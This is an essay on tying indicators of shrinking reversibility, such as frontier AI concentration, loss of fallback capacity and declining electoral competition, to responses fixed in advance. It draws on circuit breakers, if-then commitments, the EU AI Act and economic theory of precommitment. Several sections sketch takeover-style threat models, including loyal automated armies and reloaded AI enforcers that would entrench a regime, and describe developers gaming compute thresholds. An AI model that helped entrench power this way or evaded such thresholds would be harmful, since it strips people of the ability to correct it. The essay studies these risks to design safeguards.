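# Tying indicators of shrinking reversibility to responses fixed in advance

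## What a trigger is and why reversibility matters

A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that specifies the response when a measured quantity reaches a set value. American stock exchanges have one for market panics, so nobody has to judge during a panic whether it is bad enough to stop trading. When the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading stops on all the exchanges for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent closes the markets for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20 percent fall stops trading. The exchanges recalculate the levels daily, as the American securities regulator explains in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. After a close at 6,000 points, for example, the first halt comes at 5,580.

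The same device is one proposed safeguard for the transition to advanced AI. Some arrangements that take shape during that transition, such as one company's hold on the best models or one party's hold on a government, could become too entrenched to undo. Indicators would track how entrenched they were becoming. When an indicator reached a set value, it would trigger a response that governments or companies had agreed on beforehand, anything from publishing a report to breaking up a company. It is unclear whether anyone would carry out the response once it required a large sacrifice.

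The circuit breaker has all the parts that such a rule needs. Its *indicator*, the measured quantity, is the fall of the index within one day. A *threshold* is a value of the indicator at which the *response*, here a trading halt, must begin, and the circuit breaker has three. A *monitor* measures the indicator and declares the threshold crossed, and an *enforcer* carries out the response. The exchanges do both jobs. An *escape clause* is a stated condition under which the response may lapse. The 3:25 cut-off works as one, and nobody can invoke it at will because it depends only on the clock. Another rule ends the halt after 15 minutes or on the next trading day. Designers easily forget to include an ending rule, and without one an emergency measure can itself become hard to undo.

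This is an easy case, though, because everyone can see the index and the halt delays traders by only fifteen minutes. Breaking up a company, by contrast, takes an enforcer years of litigation, and a government told that its elections no longer count as competitive will dispute the measurement.

### Costly to undo and impossible to undo

Reversibility means how far people could still undo an arrangement, how much money and effort that would take, and who could do it. Lock-in occurs when the people who live under an arrangement can no longer undo it. Most entrenched arrangements are far from locked in. For example, a city that has sold its waterworks can buy them back at a high price, and a hospital that let its billing clerks go after buying software can hire and train new ones.

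The words "those who live under it" resolve a difficulty that the philosopher William MacAskill describes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If lock-in means a state that nobody can leave, the definition excludes rulers who could change course but never will, which MacAskill regards as one of the central cases. If it means any state that will probably last, it either includes too much or leaves out cases such as a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes locked in at a given moment if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. He grants that "notable" has no exact value, so there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and ordinary dependence on past events.

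That works for philosophy but poorly for a trigger, because no statistical office can measure uncertainty about the far future. A narrower question is whether the people under an arrangement can still undo it. By this test, the subjects of a ruler who could step down but won't are locked in, because they cannot make him.

A loss can also become irreversible in practice because reversing it is too expensive. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for human skill and institutional competence. Before the threshold, institutions can still find the money and people to rebuild what they have lost. Beyond it, rebuilding is still physically possible, but it would take investments so large and sustained that they compete with running the AI systems, and no rational institution would choose them. The paper leaves the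 threshold's location as a research question, but proposes that it depends on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions have delegated their work, and how the loss of capacity spreads across their layers.

There may be no sharp point past which dependence on AI becomes irreversible. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models people who lose skills as they hand tasks to AI, and its model has such a point at a critical level of AI capability. The paper says that current evidence supports the rates at which unused skills decay but not the tipping point. It suggests watching measures of skill for signs that precede abrupt change in other complex systems, such as slower recovery from disturbances and larger swings. This is reasonable to try, but so far it rests on an analogy with those systems.

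Either way, a trigger that fires at lock-in is too late by definition, because nobody is left who can carry out the response. The threshold has to be set so that the trigger fires while reversal is difficult but still possible, with a margin because nobody knows where lock-in begins.

### How advanced AI could close off the way back

Rulers have always needed other people's help to govern. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways that depending on police, intelligence services and soldiers restrains a government. If it mistreats them, or the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. Automating their jobs weakens both restraints. A state with capable enough AI might also predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government.

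MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the same point about dictators in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A dictator needs a coalition of supporters, any of whom may defect, but an automated army and civil service that follow his commands would not defect. A regime could even store a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. This would make it impossible to remove a dictator. Today, removing one is dangerous and often fails, but it can succeed because an officer may refuse to fire.

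Forethought's essay also describes how a dominant power might keep such a regime unchanged over generations. The power could train an AI to enforce a given constitution and put it in charge of the machines that police and fight. It could store copies of the AI in several places, so that losing one would not matter. As the working systems learned and drifted, it could reload the original to check them against their first purpose. The regime would then not depend on a human ruler, who would eventually die.

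Economic advantage could also become hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse show this with a toy economy whose size at time $t$ is $e^{t^2}$, so that its growth rate keeps rising. If one country has a head start of one unit of time, it is $e^{2t+1}$ times as large as its rival, which is about 20 times at $t=1$ and nearly 150 times at $t=2$, although both follow the same curve. Under ordinary exponential growth, $e^t$, the same head start keeps the ratio at about 2.7. The formula is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how a lead could become unrecoverable without any misconduct by the leader.

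These claims depend on some large assumptions. The loyal army requires AI that reliably does what its commander wants, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that there is no agreed solution to that problem. History is also evidence against permanence, since almost every regime that meant to last forever has ended. MacAskill answers that mortality and poor control over successors caused much of that turnover, and that AI could remove both, though he is not confident it will. A fair chance that the colonel's veto disappears within a few decades is enough to justify caution.

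### Three examples

*Frontier concentration* is the share of the most advanced AI capability, or of the computing power behind it, that a few developers hold. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes how a lab or country could gradually gain a lead and reinforce it until the advantage becomes structural. A trigger would start antitrust action once the top developers' share passed a set value.

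*Fallback capacity* is the ability to keep a service running without its AI system. A hospital or tax office could lose this capacity without noticing as its staff fall out of practice. If a drill showed that the capacity was below a set level, the operator would have to disclose it.

*Electoral competition* is the degree to which those in power face a real chance of losing an election and leaving office. If it fell below a set value, other governments would open consultations. This response is modeled on a proposal from Chatham House, the London policy institute, that breaches of pre-agreed "red lines" on AI risk should activate prepared international protocols.

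These responses differ a good deal in force. A court can order a company to split, while a consultation obliges nobody to change anything.

### Where the AI version comes from

AI companies have published triggers of a different kind since late 2023, in promises called *if-then commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In AI, such a commitment usually requires safeguards Y to be in place if a model has capability X. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays release or even further development.

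The primer's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model or even keep it.

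Nobody can run the real experiment, so developers use easier tests as the indicator. A model that answers biology questions poorly is unlikely to give good advice on weapons. Tests can miss abilities that better prompting would reveal, so a commitment can include a buffer and take effect when a model comes near the dangerous capability. Karnofsky also allowed for an escape clause under which a company could drop its commitments if a rival without such commitments was close to building something more capable. He expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need regulation to back them up. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for such commitments in 2025. Most of these frameworks are still voluntary.

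The European Union's AI Act already contains one version of a trigger. Under *Article 51*, as the European Commission publishes it, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore to pose systemic risk. *Article 52* supplies most of the trigger's other parts. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, which makes the rule a *rebuttable presumption*, a conclusion that follows from a number unless the affected party disproves it. The Commission decides, and it can also designate a model on its own initiative. The developer of a model designated this way may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

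Computing power is only a proxy for capability here, and it becomes less accurate over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. If the Commission left the threshold unchanged for two years, a model just below it could match one that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. The Act therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

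### Watching models and watching power

Karnofsky followed the primer with *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), which proposes six capabilities that should set off safeguards: helping amateurs with chemical and biological weapons, helping states with them, making mass persuasion cheaper, aiding state cyber operations, finding software vulnerabilities, and automating AI research. These are all things a model can do, whereas the triggers for frontier concentration, fallback capacity and electoral competition depend on who holds power and whether others can still respond.

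European law has both sorts of trigger. The AI Act's is based on the number of training operations, while that of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, is based on users and revenue. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission preliminarily brought Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under the Digital Markets Act, although neither met its numerical criteria. They were the two largest cloud providers in the EU, and the decision did not depend on what their software could do.

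Measuring power is harder than testing a model. A developer can test its own model in its own laboratory, but the evidence for a reversibility trigger is spread among companies, public offices and voters, and much of it belongs to the party under suspicion. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, which deals with planning for climate change, judges indicators by measurability, timeliness, reliability, "convincibility" and connection to institutions. Market share meets these criteria fairly well. Few organisations have ever measured their fallback capacity, and an index of electoral competition may fail to convince the government it describes, even if everyone else accepts it.

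Shrinking reversibility can weaken the enforcer. A party that has made itself nearly impossible to vote out probably appoints the regulator, whereas a regulator loses no power when a model turns out to be able to coach a novice through building a weapon. A reversibility trigger therefore has to fire early, while the enforcer is still independent, or rely on an enforcer outside the powerful party's reach.

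Crossing a reversibility threshold is also more ambiguous than crossing one for dangerous capabilities. A company may hold most of the market because its models are better, and a party may win four elections in a row because voters like it. There is no equally innocent explanation for a model that helps people make nerve gas. Reversibility thresholds will therefore produce more false alarms, and those accused of crossing them will have better arguments in their defense.

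It is also unclear when the response should end. A developer that builds the missing safeguard has met its commitment and can release the model, but lost skills or competitors may not return once the pressure eases. *The enrichment paradox* predicts that people who lose access to AI do not recover their abilities the way they lost them. A disclosure duty might therefore have to last for years.

A formal procedure can also do harm. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which a visible channel for objections makes institutions feel entitled to delegate more to AI. A threshold could have the same effect if a company with 39 percent of a market treated a 40 percent limit as permission.

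In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky himself doubted that commitments of this form suit every risk. He wrote that dangers which build up over many smaller incidents may be too hard to prepare for, and that people may handle them best by noticing bad dynamics and reacting. Loss of reversibility is mostly that kind of danger. For example, a market share rises by a point a quarter, or a trained clerk retires without a successor. But as reversibility shrinks, so does people's ability to react later. A threshold at least determines when somebody has to look at the change. This supports early, modest responses, such as an inquiry or a duty to disclose, more than drastic ones, because early evidence of approaching lock-in will be thin.

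## Why decide the response in advance

Precommitment means limiting one's own later choices, or attaching penalties to them, so that a present decision holds. It gives up freedom, so it needs a justification. A government that instead waited until one of these indicators looked alarming would know more and could pick any response, including the one it might have promised. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts that the same reasoning weakened the case for fixed rules in monetary policy until 1977, because a central bank could adopt any desirable policy without a rule. There are four arguments for precommitment, and each weakens in a different way when the danger is that people will lose the power to respond.

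### The promise that nobody will want to keep

*Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), showed how a government can end up worse off by choosing the best action at every moment. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built. Suppose houses there are worth 20 to their owners, floods would do 100 of damage to unprotected houses, and a levee costs taxpayers 50.

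| | Owners | Taxpayers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Houses and a levee | 20 | −50 | −30 |
| Houses, no levee | −80 | 0 | −80 |

People decide in the first period whether to build houses, and the government decides in the second whether to build the levee. Once the houses stand, society gets −30 with the levee and −80 without it, so the government builds it. The owners foresee this and move in, and society ends up at −30. If the government could bind itself never to build a levee, nobody would move in and society would stay at 0. But no government would want to keep that promise with the houses already there. Economists use the term *time inconsistency* when the best plan today is not the one the planner will prefer later.

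In the general version, $S$ is social welfare, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the policies in the two periods, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are people's decisions. People look ahead, so $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, and $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. A government that chooses $\pi_2$ only when the second period arrives takes $x_1$ as given and sets

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

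The best plan made at the start has one more term:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0.$$

The extra term is the effect of the expected levee on the decision to build houses. If nobody's earlier behaviour depends on the later policy, the term disappears and the government loses nothing by waiting. The result doesn't depend on short-sightedness, since the government weighs the whole future at each step. It doesn't require conflict between groups either, since it holds even in a society of identical households, as Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*.

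If an AI company expects that no regulator will dare to break it up once hospitals and ministries run on its models, it is in the owners' position and has a reason to reach that point fast. A break-up rule announced beforehand would have most of its effect on the decisions companies make well below the threshold. The argument is much weaker against drift. A billing clerk's skills fade at the same rate with or without a rule, although her employer might schedule more drills if failing one had consequences.

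The usual example of precommitment is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew can know whether to trust the earlier Ulysses or the later one. The question is easy to answer in the flood plain case, because the goal never changes and the later government would be better off if its predecessor had bound it. The question is harder with AI, because a government ten years from now will know far more than today's and may have good reasons to abandon the commitment.

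Deciding a response in advance also raises the question of who will enforce it. Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign who can repeal the laws is not bound by them. For example, a law against building levees is no use if parliament repeals it after houses go up on the floodplain. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, adds that handing enforcement to a court only moves the problem, since we must then explain why people with power obey judges.

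Levinson's answer is that governments do keep costly promises where breaking them would cost more later. Suppose that keeping a promise costs $c$ today, that breaking it loses $b$ in other people's cooperation every year from next year on, and that a benefit next year counts for $\delta$ times as much as one today. Keeping the promise pays if

$$c \le \frac{b\,\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

With $b = 10$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the promise holds as long as keeping it costs no more than 90. Now suppose that each year the others have a 50% chance of losing their power to withhold cooperation, and that they never regain it once it is lost. This halves the effective $\delta$ to 0.45 and lowers the limit to about 8. The promise becomes much more fragile because the people who could punish a breach may soon be unable to.

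In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson describes the same weakness in rulers. They need supporters to win power, but once they have beaten their rivals, they may be tempted to ignore those supporters' claims. Leaders who accept constraints have an advantage while they are still competing, because followers can believe them. This suggests asking companies and parties to accept triggers while they still need investors, customers or coalition partners.

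### Keeping a choice until there is more to know

A separate argument comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that permanently destroys a natural area whose future value is uncertain. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such development to some extent. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, called this the "irreversibility effect". It arises because a society that preserves a forest can still cut it down after learning what it is worth, while cutting it down is permanent.

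For example, a tax office can dismiss the staff who know how to run it without its AI system. Dismissing them now saves 10 this year. After a year the office will learn whether the system is reliable, and the odds are even. If it is, having let the staff go is worth another 40, and if it isn't, their absence costs 30. Assume that the office cannot rehire them. Then

$$\text{dismiss now: } 10 + \tfrac12(40) - \tfrac12(30) = 15,$$
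$$\text{wait a year: } \tfrac12(40) + \tfrac12(0) = 20.$$

Waiting is better, even though dismissing the staff now looks profitable on average and the calculation assumes no aversion to risk. Being able to choose after learning more raises the value of the later years from 5 to 20. That gain of 15, the *option value*, exceeds the 10 lost by waiting.

The result depends on the office learning something. If it learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth only 5, and it should dismiss the staff at once. Waiting would also be worth only 5 if the managers, under pressure to cut the budget, were going to dismiss the staff whatever they learned. An option has value only if somebody will use it, which connects option value with time inconsistency. Option value alone justifies caution now, but it justifies a trigger, such as a rule that the staff stay if the system fails a test, only where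 people would otherwise ignore what they learned.

Waiting can be irreversible too. A hospital that delays adopting a good diagnostic system loses patients it could have saved, and a country that holds back may never recover its position. A binding rule also removes an option, because a government with discretion can still adopt a rule next year, while one that has bound itself cannot easily go back. These are good objections to drastic responses that are hard to undo, such as breaking up a company, but they are much weaker against mild ones such as a disclosure duty, which parliament can quickly repeal.

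### A condition that sceptics can accept

People who disagree about AI risk may still agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky presents this as a main attraction of if-then commitments. Someone who expects a dangerous capability soon sees such a commitment as a promise of real safeguards, while someone who thinks the capability is decades away sees it as little more than a promise to run tests. Suppose the tests cost a company 1 unit and the safeguards cost 100. A sceptic who puts the chance of needing the safeguards at 2 percent expects to pay 3 units in total. A colleague who puts it at 50 percent expects to pay 51 and may consider that cheap.

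Karnofsky adds that a fixed condition gives people something to prepare for. Evaluators know what to test for, and a company that expects the capability in a few years can start hiring security staff now. A competition authority could likewise draft a plan for splitting up a company before it needs to use it.

But this agreement rests on different guesses about the future, and it comes under strain when events prove some of them wrong. The sceptic who budgeted 3 now owes 100, and has a strong reason to dispute the test. Still, backing out is more embarrassing than never having signed, because by then the promise is public and the preparations have begun.

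The argument also applies poorly to market concentration. A sceptic about bioweapons doubts that the "if" will ever come true, but a sceptic about concentration may expect one company to dominate and think it harmless or even desirable. That person objects to the "then" and will not agree to it, however unlikely the "if" is. Agreement is easier to reach on electoral competition, since nearly every party says it will hold fair elections and would find it awkward to refuse a condition that only cheats should ever meet. For market share, the best time to agree is while several companies have similar shares and none knows whether it will be the one to exceed the threshold. Levinson mentions a similar bargain in politics, where parties that expect to alternate in power may tacitly agree to leave the courts independent.

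### A line that everyone can see

The last argument concerns the people who would have to resist. The political scientist Barry Weingast treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In the game that Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, uses, a ruler faces two groups, A and B, and can violate the rights of either. Each group then decides whether to challenge the ruler or acquiesce. Challenging is costly, and the ruler falls only if both groups do it. Suppose that each group starts with 8, a violation takes 3 from its victim, and a challenge costs 1. If the ruler violates B's rights, the groups end up with these amounts:

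| | B challenges | B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| A challenges | A 7, B 7 | A 7, B 5 |
| A acquiesces | A 8, B 4 | A 8, B 5 |

A does better by standing aside whatever B does. B knows this and gives in, because a payoff of 5 is better than 4. The ruler can therefore rob one group as long as the other is comfortable.

This can change if the game repeats. Suppose both groups expect that if either stands aside once, neither will ever defend the other again, and the ruler will take 3 from each of them every year. If A stands aside, it saves 1 today but loses 3 in every later year. Joining B is at least as good for A if $1 \le 3\delta/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the weight A gives to next year relative to this year. This holds whenever $\delta$ is at least ¼. A ruler who expects the groups to defend each other leaves them alone. Weingast calls limits on a ruler self-enforcing when, as here,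 respecting them is in the ruler's own interest.

For this to work, A and B must recognise the same act as a violation. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) extends the game to many citizens, who each see only how they themselves are doing. If small protests also go unnoticed, every equilibrium of the model leaves the citizens with nothing. Regular elections help because everybody can see when a ruler cancels one or rigs it blatantly. A published threshold could serve the same purpose for less visible changes. Opposition parties, judges and foreign governments might each have private doubts about a country's elections, and if the indicator fell below the threshold, they would all know to object at the same time. Kydland and Prescott similarly recommended simple rules so that it would be obvious when a policymaker departed from them.

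Making a line public does not ensure that it is a good one. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* argues that the American Takings Clause, which protects private property from the government, was meant as such a focal point, and the property it protected included slaves. A public line also does not guarantee that anyone will act when it is crossed. In Fearon's model, passivity remains an equilibrium, since a citizen who expects no one else to protest has no reason to. Constitutions are about as public as a line can be, yet Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of only sixteen years.

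Automation could break the mechanism. In Fearon's model, the ruler falls when at least $k$ of $n$ citizens protest. $k$ is low partly because rulers need other people to carry out their orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013) examine how this dependence on administrators can make a government obey legal limits. As AI replaces administrators and soldiers, $k$ rises. Once $k$ exceeds $n$, the ruler stays in power even if every citizen agrees that the ruler has crossed the line and protests.

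### The case for discretion

All four arguments assume that the people who write the rule roughly know what they are guarding against, which they may not. For example, a trigger based on market share would miss a developer that stopped selling its best model and used it only in-house. Federal Reserve economist Orphanides (1999) examined a model with Kydland and Prescott's inconsistency problem in which discretion also brings useful flexibility, and found that adopting a rule was optimal only under certain circumstances. Kydland and Prescott themselves suggested that, except in emergencies, rule changes should take effect slowly, for example two years after Congress passes them.

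Jon Elster, the philosopher who made Ulysses a standard example in this field, once treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves. In *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster 2000), he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind. Seip had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and notes that Ulysses also constrained others by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

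Levinson's examples support Seip's remark. In 1946, by one account, Democrats in Congress expected to lose the presidency and passed procedural rules that made it hard for federal agencies to undo the New Deal. A leading AI company might favour a threshold that its rivals will reach first, and a governing party might write triggers that only its successors could trip. So it matters who drafts the trigger, and whether they would accept it if their opponents controlled it. But a rule written to restrain others can still preserve reversibility, as long as those others include whoever is closest to locking in an advantage.

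A commitment can fall between a fixed rule and full discretion. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) considers a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Average inflation falls, but the banker responds poorly to shocks to output. The government therefore keeps the right to dismiss the banker, but takes a loss if it does. If that loss is 20 units, the government will tolerate a decision that does 5 units of damage but not one that does 50. The banker knows this and gives way when a shock is extreme, so the government doesn't need to dismiss anyone.

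A trigger could have the same feature if the government could suspend the response only through a recorded vote, with published reasons and an expiry date. The escape clause in Karnofsky's primer has no such conditions. Making the conditions a strong enough deterrent is difficult because their effect depends on how much power the government already has. A recorded vote is risky for a government with a narrow majority and a hostile press, but a party that controls both parliament and the press risks almost nothing by holding one, so suspending the response becomes easier as reversibility shrinks. To keep the deterrent strong, someone the party does not control has to impose it, such as a court it did not appoint or a foreign government that can withhold money.

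## How to set a threshold

If a trigger's threshold is too low, companies and governments pay for responses that nobody needed, and if it is too high, the response comes too late to help. The right balance depends on what the response costs, so a disclosure duty and a break-up shouldn't share a threshold.

### When an alarm justifies a response

Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real once the indicator has crossed the threshold. A needless response costs $F$. Failing to respond to a real danger costs $M$, which is the harm that the response would have prevented minus the cost of responding. On average, it is better to respond when

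$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

The probability $p$ that an alarm is right is often much lower than the accuracy of the indicator suggests. Suppose that 2 percent of the cases a monitor checks are dangerous, and that the indicator crosses the threshold in 90 percent of the dangerous cases and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 20 are dangerous, and 18 of them cause an alarm. Of the 980 harmless cases, 49 also cause an alarm. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27 percent, are right.

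Suppose $M$ is 50. A disclosure duty that costs 1 has a cut-off of 1/51, or about 2 percent, so the alarm easily justifies it. A break-up that costs 20 has a cut-off of 20/70, or about 29 percent, so the same alarm does not quite justify it.

The conclusion that disclosure is justified is much more reliable than the conclusion that the break-up is not. The base rate of 2 percent is a guess, since there is no record of past AI lock-ins. If it were 2.2 percent, 28.8 percent of alarms would be correct, which is enough to justify the break-up. The disclosure duty would be justified even if only one case in 800 were dangerous.

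Mild responses can therefore have sensitive thresholds. Suppose the monitor lowers the threshold for disclosure until the indicator catches 98 percent of dangerous cases and flags 20 percent of harmless ones. Only 9 percent of alarms are then correct, but that is well above the 2 percent cut-off. For the break-up, the monitor could raise the threshold until the indicator catches 60 percent of dangerous cases and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. About 55 percent of those alarms are correct, which is enough. The higher threshold misses 8 of the 20 dangerous cases, but nearly all of them will already have triggered the disclosure duty.

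$M$ is even harder to estimate than the base rate. In the break-up example, $M = 50$ means that the break-up prevents 70 units of harm and causes 20. If it has an even chance of working, it prevents 35 on average, so $M$ falls to 15 and the cut-off rises to 57 percent. Someone who thinks permanent lock-in would be almost infinitely bad gets a cut-off near zero, and could justify breaking up any company on almost any evidence. I would trust the formula to rank responses by how much evidence they need, but not to approve a drastic one.

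### Leaving enough time

A response also has to arrive while it can still work. Suppose a company's share of frontier computing power grows by 2 points a month. The monitor takes 3 months to collect and publish the figures, and litigation takes another 18. The share grows by 42 points in those 21 months, so the threshold must lie 42 points below the point of no return. In general, if $L$ is the point of no return, $g$ the monthly growth, $r$ the reporting time and $e$ the time the response takes, the threshold can be no higher than

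$$T = L - g(r + e).$$

With $L$ at 80 percent, the trigger has to fire at 38 percent. If the share grew by 3 points a month, it would have to fire at 17 percent, a share that several harmless companies might hold at once. Slow responses need early thresholds, which produce more false alarms. A break-up is slow, and it is expensive if the alarm is false.

Eighteen months may also be optimistic. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, recalls that the government's challenge to El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of its only potential rival took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court. At 2 points a month, a share would grow by 408 points in that time, so no threshold could be early enough. Congress dealt with the problem in 1976 through the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which made companies report large mergers in advance and wait before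 completing them.

An AI trigger could copy this with a quick holding order, such as a ban on buying rivals or signing exclusive chip contracts while the court case continues. If the order took 2 months and stopped the share from growing, its threshold could be only 10 points below the point of no return.

Another way to gain time is to act on a forecast, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, which the company can declare met if it observes or expects the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. But outsiders can't easily check a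 forecast, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

### Gaming the number

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Setting a threshold gives them a reason, and American merger law provides unusually good evidence of how they react.

In 2001, Congress raised the size above which companies had to report a merger in advance from $10 million to $50 million (American Economic Association, *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws*, 2019). The change did not legalize any mergers. Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) compared deals that no longer needed reporting with larger ones that still did, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply.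 Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies reacting to weaker scrutiny.

Companies also made their deals harder to find. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, looked at more than 123,000 mergers announced between 1994 and 2011, about 60 percent of which had no published price. After 2001, deals without a published price increased by nearly 50 percent relative to deals with one. Lawyers had been warning clients that an announcement could alert the authorities. Wollmann worked out some of the missing prices by subtracting the prices of a buyer's known deals from the yearly acquisition spending in its accounts, and most came to between $10 million and $100 million. Including the hidden deals raised the estimate of output affected by exempt mergers between competitors from $273 billion to $658 billion.

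This does not prove that the extra mergers did harm. Stapp points out that the industry categories in the 2019 study are much broader than real markets, and that companies may have bought smaller rivals simply because doing so had become cheaper. However, Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, finds that exempt mergers increased concentration and worsened hospitalisation and mortality rates. That study covers only one industry, but even Stapp accepts that the new reporting rule affected which mergers companies attempted.

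An AI developer near a limit on computing power could appear to stay under it by renting chips through a partner or moving them to an affiliate, so the indicator should count all the computing power a company controls, whatever the contract is called. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered five large technology companies to list a decade of acquisitions, it found over 1,000 that they had not reported. The companies would have had to report many of them if the rules had counted debt and deferred payments. Similarly, a hospital that knows the date of a drill can rehearse for it, so tests of fallback capacity should come without warning.

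### Numbers that go out of date

An indicator can also fail without anyone gaming it, because a government can revoke the rule that contains it. The American federal government had a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations but revoked the executive order that set it, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*. The AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ training operations is still in force. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

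Training computation becomes a less accurate proxy for capability over time, in two opposite ways. The computation needed for a given capability falls each year, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that it falls threefold a year, but the fall may be much larger, since *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times. Developers are also using more computation, so more models cross the threshold, including many that are no longer near the frontier. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments.

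The Commission can't adjust one threshold for both of these trends, because they require opposite changes. A regulator worried about a fixed capability, such as help with weapons, should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, while one that wants to supervise only the most advanced developers should raise it as the frontier moves.

Computation used after training makes the proxy worse. A model can answer better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Ansari suggests that such a model might need only $10^{24}$ training operations to reach a capability that requires $10^{26}$ in a model that answers in one pass. None of the thresholds Ansari reviews counts this later computation. Developers can also build on an existing model, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the usual cost of fine-tuning at less than 1 percent of the cost of the original training.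 Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine, but not as the only test.

A measure of frontier concentration would avoid part of this problem, because a company's share of all frontier computing power remains meaningful even when the total grows tenfold. But the monitor would still have to keep updating which chips and models count as frontier.

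### Close to the threshold and unable to tell

Measuring capability directly is more relevant than counting operations, but the results can be inconclusive. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached its thresholds but tests could not establish whether they had passed them (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer cite poor results as evidence of safety, but passing does not show that the models are dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It also found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

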